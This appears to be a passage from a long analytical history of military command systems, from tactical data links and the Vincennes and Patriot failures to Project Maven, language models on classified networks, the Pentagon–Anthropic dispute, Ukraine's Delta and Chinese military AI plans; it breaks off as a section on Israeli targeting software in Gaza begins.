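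The oldest of these connections were tactical data links, radio channels over which computers exchange the positions and identities of the objects they track. On Link 11, which Western navies adopted in the 1960s, a control station calls on each ship in turn to transmit. Link 16, which spread in the 1990s, divides each second into 128 slots and assigns members their own slots, so the network does not depend on any single member. On both links, the computers must agree on what they are tracking. Two ships that detect the same aircraft may each give it a track number, and one of those numbers must then be dropped.

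At higher headquarters, the Global Command and Control System (GCCS) replaced WWMCCS in 1996. It used commercial workstations instead of mainframes, and its main product was a common map that combined tracks from all the services. GCCS ran over SIPRNET, a network for secret information that uses the internet's protocols on separate, encrypted lines. A similar network, JWICS, carries top-secret intelligence. Staff could now search for information instead of waiting for someone to send it, which also made theft easier. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of battlefield reports from classified networks.

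On the ground, the US Army wanted above all to stop its soldiers from shooting one another, because friendly fire had caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. Its Blue Force Tracking system put a satellite-navigation receiver and a transmitter in each vehicle. The vehicle reported its position every few minutes and appeared as a blue symbol on other users' maps. More than 1,000 vehicles entered Iraq with the system in 2003.

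### Network-centric warfare

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out a theory of these developments in a 1998 article for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They argued that military power would come less from individual ships and aircraft than from the connections between them. Connected forces would share information and so understand the situation in the same way, which would let units coordinate with each other without waiting for orders and act faster than the enemy could respond.

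The theory borrowed the computer industry's rule of thumb that a network's value grows roughly with the square of its size. Ten units can form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), while 100 units can form 4,950. But the number of possible connections does not measure the quality of the information passing over them. The network spreads false reports as quickly as true ones, and the people reading the screens have no more attention than before.

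The invasion of Iraq in 2003 seemed to support the theory, because American forces took Baghdad in three weeks. But while divisional headquarters often had a good picture of the enemy, many units below them lost their data connections whenever they moved. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates on 2 April expecting at most one Iraqi brigade, but three attacked during the night. Marcone told MIT's *Technology Review* in 2004 that he had received almost no warning. Blue Force Tracking worked well throughout, though it showed only friendly vehicles.

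Insurgents were even harder to map. Major General Michael Flynn, the senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, complained in January 2010 that his organisation knew a great deal about bomb-laying networks but very little about the population they lived among. The best evidence for the theory comes from the special operations task force in Iraq. Its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, reported that its raids rose from 18 in August 2004 to about 300 in August 2006, after analysts and raiding teams began sharing within hours what they found. He gave as much credit to putting people from different agencies in the same room as to the network. The number of raids doesn't show how well they worked, and violence in Iraq was rising over the same two years.

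### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced combat system, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track many targets at once. Its tapes survived, so investigators could compare what the computers had recorded with what the crew believed. The comparison appears in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988):

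| | What the data showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II, linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing, 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 383 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Steady, inside its air corridor | Turning to attack |

The crew had about seven minutes between first detecting the aircraft and hitting it, and the captain, Will Rogers, had less than four to decide after learning of the possible threat. Meanwhile, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks. The flight had left 27 minutes late from an airfield that fighters also used, and it did not answer radio warnings. The pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency channel, and the warnings did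 not make clear which aircraft they were for.

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen, his equipment began listening for replies from the plane's position. The selection followed the plane as it moved, but the listening area stayed over the airfield, where he left it for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft parked there could have answered, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. He reported the airliner as an F-14. An officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, but did not change the crew's minds.

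The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Aegis's large screens could not show altitude, so an operator had to read it on a small display and compare it with the previous reading from memory. The petty officer who kept calling out the descent may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort the evidence to fit what they expect. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missile struck. This could explain why people later remembered that number, but not why they warned of a descent before the captain fired.

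Later analysts have suggested another cause, a change of track number. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over Link 11 as 4474, and the system then renumbered it 4131. By the last two minutes, 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner, and the tapes show that an operator on the *Vincennes* called up its track for five seconds. The investigators ruled out a mix-up on the link because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once, but someone could still have asked for the airliner by its old number. This could plausibly explain some of the wrong reports, but it has not been proven.

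Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. General George Crist of Central Command thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist censured the air-defence officer who had passed it on without looking at his display. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered it unlikely that correct data would have changed the outcome, put most of the blame on Iran, and had the censure withdrawn. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe himself had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its corridor.

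Crist's view seems more convincing than Crowe's. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals, so he was still open to evidence. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, who was following the same aircraft from 18 miles away, had judged it no threat, but he was in less danger because it was not flying towards him.

Critics outside the Navy objected to how the whole inquiry was framed. One complaint was that it blamed the crew rather than the equipment, as reflected in the title of Time's report on the early findings, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. Crowe conceded part of this by asking for displays that separated the vital data from the rest. Critics also questioned why the ship was there. According to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), it had chased the gunboats into Iranian territorial waters, while its radio warnings were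 telling the airliner that the ship was in international waters.

### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery never fired at the missile because its computer was searching for it in the wrong place. The battery's crew had no correct data to check, whereas some had been available during the 1979 and 1980 alarms and on the *Vincennes*.

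GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer worked with 24 bits, and cutting the number off there made it too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so the error had grown:

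100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

This mattered because of the range gate. Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer used its speed and the time of detection to predict where it would be next, and ignored everything outside a small area around that point. The longer the computer ran, the further the area moved from the missile:

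| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are based on a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the final shift would be closer to 575 metres. Either way, GAO estimates that Patriot would lose its target after running for about 20 hours, and this battery had run for five times as long.

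The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others, so the computer was subtracting a time with one error from a time with another. A consistently slow clock should not have caused this trouble, because a prediction depends on the time between two detections and most of the error would have cancelled out.

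The Army had two weeks' warning, having received Israeli data on 11 February which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running. Engineers released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February the Army told Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause problems, without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for days, since the designers had expected it to move every few hours to avoid Soviet attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute.

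GAO reported that the corrected software arrived a day after the attack. Army papers cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that the tape carrying it had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to travel within the country. Parnas had warned that programmers get military software to work by repairing it in use, and Patriot's engineers changed its software six times during the crisis and war. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders because they feared shutting the system down, so the evidence of the fault came from Israel.

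### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

Despite Dhahran, the Army came out of the 1991 war with great confidence in Patriot. Outside scientists doubted the Army's claims of success against Scuds, and the argument was still going when Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues reviewed it in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). The war also had a lasting effect on how crews used the system. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army had at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step.

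In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. Patriot units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a combination of faults. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, using criteria that covered every such missile in the world, although only Iraq's were relevant. The jet's identification equipment did not reply, probably because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United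 States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so they fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found an American F/A-18.

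US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on an important point, because it says that the headquarters ordered the launch. It adds that two batteries had reported the same missile, which made everyone "increasingly confident". If Hawley is right about interference, it probably caused both radars to make the same mistake, and sharing their reports over the network made the error look confirmed.

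The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, blamed three weaknesses for the two mistaken shots. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not reliably share what they detected, and a battery could be "very much alone", although theorists of network-centric warfare had begun to take such sharing for granted five years earlier. The third weakness was a "largely automatic" way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software. That suited a massive missile attack, but this war had nine enemy missiles and 41,000 allied sorties. The mistaken shots amounted to about 1 per 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements.

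The Army knew from a series of tests that Patriot's computer misclassified aircraft, but operators' training, which consisted mostly of "rote drills", never covered this, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that 12 years of concentrating on missiles had weakened the crews' ability to follow aircraft. The general in charge of Army air defence described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley calls the result automation bias, which psychologists had already produced in laboratory experiments.

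The board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army began teaching them to question the computer. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, and that officials count a system as under human control if there is "a warm body" at the console. He would keep automatic mode, which a crew would need against dozens of missiles at once. On the *Vincennes*, the computer was right and the crew did not look at it closely enough, so telling crews to trust the computer less would not always help.

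Mistakes of this kind have continued. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the first clear signs of the error were a friendly symbol on the supposed missile's track and a voice on the radio saying "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser also fired a second missile, which narrowly missed another American jet.

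### More video than analysts could use

Crews in these cases had minutes to check a few numbers, while intelligence analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had more time but far too much material to review. *The New York Times* reported in January 2010 that Air Force drones had collected about 24 years of video over the two countries in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007. Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, warned that the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data".

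About 105 people, each watching for 2,000 hours a year, could have watched 24 years of video, or about 210,000 hours, once in a year. But analysts also had to write down what they saw, compare it with other intelligence and answer questions from troops. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2010 that one Predator drone's video required 19 analysts. Recordings were hard to search afterwards because nobody had labelled most of what they showed.

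New sensors were about to make the shortage of analysts much worse. An ordinary drone camera covers a small area, while the Air Force's Gorgon Stare used several cameras to film a whole town at once. Cartwright estimated that one drone with such equipment would need 2,000 analysts, about a hundred times as many as a Predator. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, head of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, said it would need eight million analysts to examine by hand all the commercial satellite images it expected over the next 20 years.

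Too much information could also lead people to overlook what analysts had already noticed. In February 2010 American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A drone had followed the vehicles for hours, and analysts had reported seeing children. Military officials told *The New York Times* that the drone's crew in Nevada had given those reports too little weight while also handling the video, radio calls and dozens of text messages. More analysts would not have solved that problem, but the Pentagon was mainly concerned about unwatched video, and in April 2017 it set up Project Maven to have machine-learning software search the video first.

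## Machine learning in intelligence analysis and command, 2017–2026

Project Maven's software could search drone video only after people had trained it with labelled images. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, had ordered the project, and Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it. His team began by having workers draw a box around each object of interest in an image and name it. By December 2017 they had labelled 150,000 images, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

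The software learns by guessing its own boxes and names for these images. A training program measures how far the guesses are from the human ones, then adjusts the software's internal numbers slightly so that the next guesses come closer. After many rounds, the software can mark objects in new video and give each one a confidence score. Somebody still has to choose the minimum score for a detection to appear on the screen. If they set it low, analysts will waste time on rocks that look like trucks, and if they set it high, some real trucks will never appear.

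Accuracy also falls when new video looks different from the training images. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army developed Maven, reports that soldiers noticed the software getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers then improved it. Bloomberg reported the same year that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

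That gap matters less when analysts are short of time. If the two figures are the share of vehicles found, analysts who can watch only a tenth of the video would find 8.4 per cent of all the vehicles, while the software would find 60 per cent. This is a good reason to let software search first, as long as someone checks what it finds.

### From Google to the 18th Airborne Corps

Google was one of the first companies to work on Maven. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter saying that it should not be in the business of war. The protest led Google not to renew its contract, and the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Maven continued, and Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, soon became its main industry partner. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and has since agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified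 networks.

Cukor had always wanted more than a video search tool. He had written about connecting intelligence, which finds targets, with operations, which attacks them. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina whose troops deploy at short notice, was willing to work with him. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, starting with a tabletop game in its basement. About every 90 days, soldiers tried out a new version of the software and told the developers what was wrong with it. At least 21 companies took part. This work produced the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main AI-enabled software for combining intelligence, managing targets and directing operations.

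### One target in the software

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, describes the system from public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Together with Probasco's account, it makes it possible to follow a single target. Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked near a farm:

1. **Feeds.** The video reaches Maven along with satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
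2. **Detection.** A computer-vision model puts a yellow box around the launcher and suggests a label.
3. **Validation.** An analyst confirms or corrects the label, and can check what other sensors recorded at the same place.
4. **Selection.** Staff decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is compared with others.
5. **Matching.** The software lists the aircraft, guns and missiles that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
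6. **Order.** The request goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, the firing unit receives the target data through the system.
7. **Assessment.** Analysts look at new video or images of the site and record the damage.

Staff used to copy each detection by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven puts every step on one screen. It remains a decision-support system, but it influences people's decisions by determining which objects have boxes around them and which weapon is at the top of the list. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but gives no error rates to support this.

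### What the speed claims measure

The most impressive published figure comes from Probasco, who reports that with Maven, about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her evidence came from interviews with people involved in the project and a visit to one exercise, and she does not define "performance". She is also comparing a cell that was fighting a war with exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. The count of 20 excludes the engineers at the 21 companies. Even if the true ratio were ten to one instead of a hundred to one, the saving in staff would be large.

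Other figures describe how many targets a headquarters can handle, or hopes to. Those for the corps's real operation and its hopes come from GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), those for the war with Iran in 2026 from officials and CSIS, and the last from Probasco:

| Setting | Figure | Rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 18th Airborne Corps, real operation | 55 targets processed a day | 55 |
| War with Iran, 38 days | 13,000 targets struck | about 340 |
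| War with Iran, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 targets struck | more than 1,000 |
| The corps's hope for future AI tools | 5,000 targets a day | 5,000 |
| Army leaders' goal | 1,000 decisions an hour | 24,000 if sustained |

These rates are not strictly comparable, because a "decision" in the last row includes dismissing a target. Under the Army's goal, each of a cell's 20 members would have 72 seconds per target, even if they did nothing but make decisions. If two people had to agree on every target and took the same 72 seconds, the cell would make only 500 decisions an hour.

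Officials often say that Maven made targeting ten times faster, but they do not all mean the same thing. Central Command told GAO that the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day had risen tenfold. CSIS describes the first day of the war with Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Neither gives the earlier number. Figures from the first day of a war can also overstate Maven's effect, because planners can choose many of the targets in advance and the number of strikes depends on aircraft and missiles as well as software.

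An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses American satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, the work is now fifty times faster and takes 2 per cent of the time it once did. But Cukor has said that before Maven, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Even if software gathered all the data instantly, the work would be only about 33 times faster. For a fiftyfold gain, people would also have to spend at least a third less time on the analysis. All of these figures are rough spoken estimates, so the calculation proves little, but it is a reason to ask whether the largest claimed gains come partly from people thinking less.

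The number of users is better documented. Maven had more than 20,000 in May 2025. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. These figures fit Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Some of the growth comes from orders to use Maven as well as enthusiasm for it. The Marine Corps now requires units to send their situation reports through an app inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System*. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

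### What language models add

Computer vision labels objects in images, while language models work with related reports, plans and messages and let staff ask questions in ordinary English. An officer might ask which air-defence units have moved in the past two days. The software would search the data for relevant records and pass them to the model, which would write an answer. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that such models can also go through thousands of detections to find patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and suggest courses of action.

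Palantir's documents describe several tools of this kind in Maven. One answers questions about documents that users upload, another lets staff set up assistants that draw on their unit's data, and a third helps with the slow legal process of clearing intelligence to share with allies. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received several proposed plans and passed one on for action without leaving the conversation. The demonstration illustrated features Palantir was planning, so it is weak evidence of what headquarters do today.

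An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture underneath it in a second or two, but checking a summary of 300 reports requires reading the reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Links to the original reports help readers catch false statements, but they don't show what the model left out.

Getting these models onto military networks took longer than building the tools. A supplier has to install the model on approved equipment inside the classified network rather than connect the network to a model on the public internet. Stanley says getting from a first announcement to permission to operate there can take 18 months. In November 2024 Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model, Claude, to classified networks. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the summer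 of 2025, but in February 2026 Claude was still the only one of their models on classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

The Pentagon opened a separate website for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. It first offered Google's Gemini and later added models from OpenAI and xAI. DW reported that more than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months. The Pentagon said the site had cut many tasks "from months to days".

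In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official as saying that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. Another official had told staff not to bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once, a rule that raises the number of users whether or not the work improves.

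### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's reliance on a single model became a problem in early 2026, when it renegotiated its contract with Anthropic and sought the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two existing restrictions, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Officials said that arguing with a supplier over individual uses, before or after an operation, was unworkable. The capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, in which American forces reportedly used Claude, added to the tension. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the operation afterwards, but Anthropic denied this.

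On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Hegseth's announcement barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Within a day, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks. It said the deal reflected its principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force". These are close to Anthropic's two concerns, although a person can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot. The disagreement was probably as much about who decides which uses are acceptable as about the uses themselves.

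Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the summer, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, including in Maven. The designation upheld in Washington was still in force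 then.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon extended its deadline for removing Claude more than once. By 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude, and Maven had switched months earlier. Reports of the war with Iran describe American forces using Claude in Maven, although the Pentagon had called its maker a security risk. Michael says that Maven's users prefer the newer models from OpenAI and find xAI's faster. He had an interest in saying so, but the switch suggests that the military can replace a language model, though slowly and with difficulty.

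By May the Pentagon had approved models from eight companies for secret and more highly classified networks, so it has alternatives if one of those companies withdraws or falls behind. But these approvals don't protect it against losing Palantir, whose software connects the models to the data and to the people using them.

### A permanent programme for an unfinished concept

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would make it a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. His memo presented Maven as the foundation for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the US programme to link the sensors and weapons of all services and allies.

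The Pentagon began CJADC2 in 2019 with the slogan "every sensor to every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. A working group of officials from across the department has since described CJADC2 as a "warfighting function" and said that it is not an acquisition programme and has no single defined end state. Its practical aim is to let systems exchange data automatically. Analysts in many operations centres still copy data between systems by hand, as targeting staff did before Maven.

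GAO's April 2025 report found that after nearly six years the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 and no way to measure progress. Officials at several of the 11 combatant commands, which run American operations by region or function, could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a separate programme. Experiments had produced useful results, but other units often did not hear about them. Excessive classification was another obstacle, and the group leading CJADC2 had no power to change the rules.

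These complaints resemble GAO's criticism of WWMCCS in 1979, when each command had also bought what suited it. The commands had sensible reasons both times, because a commander with an urgent problem cannot wait for a common standard. GAO made three recommendations in 2025. The Pentagon accepted two and partly accepted the third, but GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026. GAO found a similar weakness in the Army's new command system, which the Army hopes to give to 11 divisions and four corps by 2032. According to GAO, the Army has not worked out which units will receive it each year or what it will cost in the long run.

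In the meantime Maven is spreading to every command and becoming the common system that CJADC2 never defined. Budget documents described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) show how quickly the Pentagon wants to expand the programme that pays for Maven and related command software:

| Fiscal year | Planned or requested spending |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million |
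| 2026 | More than $240 million |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion |
| 2028–2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year |

The 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion for wider access to Maven. That one-year sum exceeds the ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion that the Pentagon set in 2025 for its Maven contract through 2029. Officials also want Maven to cover logistics, force readiness and budgeting. During the war with Iran, they found that they lacked a good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of their ammunition stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

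There is a strong case for settling on Maven, because a common system that works is more useful to commanders than a better one that exists only in strategy papers, and soldiers helped to shape it. But officials from several organisations had already told GAO they feared being unable to leave one supplier's AI software without great cost. The Pentagon found it difficult to replace a language model that had been on its classified networks for less than two years. Replacing Maven would be much harder once 100,000 people work in it and other companies build their products to run on it.

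Funding also leaves GAO's question about goals unanswered. When the Pentagon appointed a new director for Maven in 2026, a spokesperson did not say whether every command could use the latest version, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*. Without agreed measures, the evidence of progress is mostly user numbers and counts of targets struck, which would not show whether commanders make better decisions.

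### Ukraine's Delta and NATO's purchase

Ukraine's Delta system has much the same purpose, but it grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who began flying reconnaissance drones for the army after Russia's first invasion in 2014. Delta is a shared online map that soldiers can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. Units add what they see, and the map combines their reports with drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. The government formally adopted Delta in February 2023 and allowed its developers to keep the data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles.

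Kateryna Bondar asked in a 2024 paper for CSIS whether Ukraine already had working CJADC2 technology, and concluded that it largely did. Delta had grown into a set of connected tools, including secure messaging, mission planning and a service that streams video from many drones at once. Ukraine's defence ministry says that software called Avengers searches this video and recognises about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. That figure must include many repeated sightings of the same vehicles, so it is a better measure of the software's workload than of Russian strength.

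Ukraine had advantages that the Pentagon lacks. It was fighting for survival, had fewer old systems to connect, and could accept security risks that American officials would reject. Soldiers could open Delta on almost any device, which gave an enemy many devices to attack. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had used a defence ministry email account to send Delta's users fake security updates containing software that stole their files.

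NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System instead of building its own. Its communications agency completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's operations. The agency said the purchase took only six months from the statement of requirements, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. Using the same software as American forces should make it easier to share data, although GAO found that agreements between governments are often the real obstacle. For instance, the United States could not put Japan and Australia in the same network if they had not agreed to exchange certain data with each other. The purchase also makes European commanders dependent on the same American company as the Pentagon.

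### China's plans and its analysts' doubts

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects AI to change command as much as computer networks did, and calls the result "intelligentised" warfare. Xi Jinping called for faster development of military intelligentisation in 2017, and the government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". According to the Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on Chinese military power, the PLA adopted "multi-domain precision warfare" as its core operational concept in 2021. Under this concept, the PLA would use a network of sensors, large data sets and AI to find weak points in an opponent's military system, then strike them with forces from several services. The concept clearly resembles CJADC2, and each side cites the other's plans as a reason to speed up its own.

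Purchases suggest that China is acting on its plans. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military organisations had awarded in 2020, and found that they covered intelligence analysis and decision support as well as drones. The study included only contracts that the PLA had made public, so the PLA's secret work could be quite different.

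China's interest stems partly from dissatisfaction with its own officers. PLA newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Software that proposes plans could make up for some of this inexperience, but inexperienced officers are less able to recognise a bad plan.

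Chinese specialists see many of these difficulties themselves. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The specialists wrote that the PLA lacked good military data for training AI, that its sensors and networks might not supply what the software needed in a war, and that commanders could not tell how a system had reached its conclusions. Some may have stressed these problems to win funding for research into them. But Chinese journals tend not to publish open criticism of policy, so the doubts that do appear are probably acceptable and fairly common inside the PLA.

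Most of the articles came out before language models became widely useful, and Chinese researchers have since adapted such models for military work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that scientists at PLA-linked institutions had built a tool called ChatBIT on an openly available model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. This shows that the PLA's researchers can obtain capable models cheaply, but 100,000 records is a small dataset, which supports the complaints about data.

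Chinese claims of speed need the same caution as American ones. In 2025 Reuters described researchers at Xi'an Technological University who said that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. The planners would then have to assess one scenario every 17 seconds, which no staff does, so the comparison is almost no evidence of the quality of the software's plans. Nobody outside the PLA knows how much of this work has reached its operational headquarters.

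## Errors in AI-assisted operations, 2023–2026

Neither the American nor the Israeli military publishes an error rate for AI-assisted targeting. Most of what the public knows about errors in AI-assisted operations comes from journalists' reports on three cases: Israel's use of software to propose targets in Gaza from October 2023, an American strike on a school in Iran in February 2026, and a false American intelligence report about a Chinese ship that spring. The journalists relied heavily on anonymous officers and officials, who described what people did in more detail than what the software did.

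### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and another called Lavender to help identify people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army had previously produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new software produced 100 in one day during the 2021 war.

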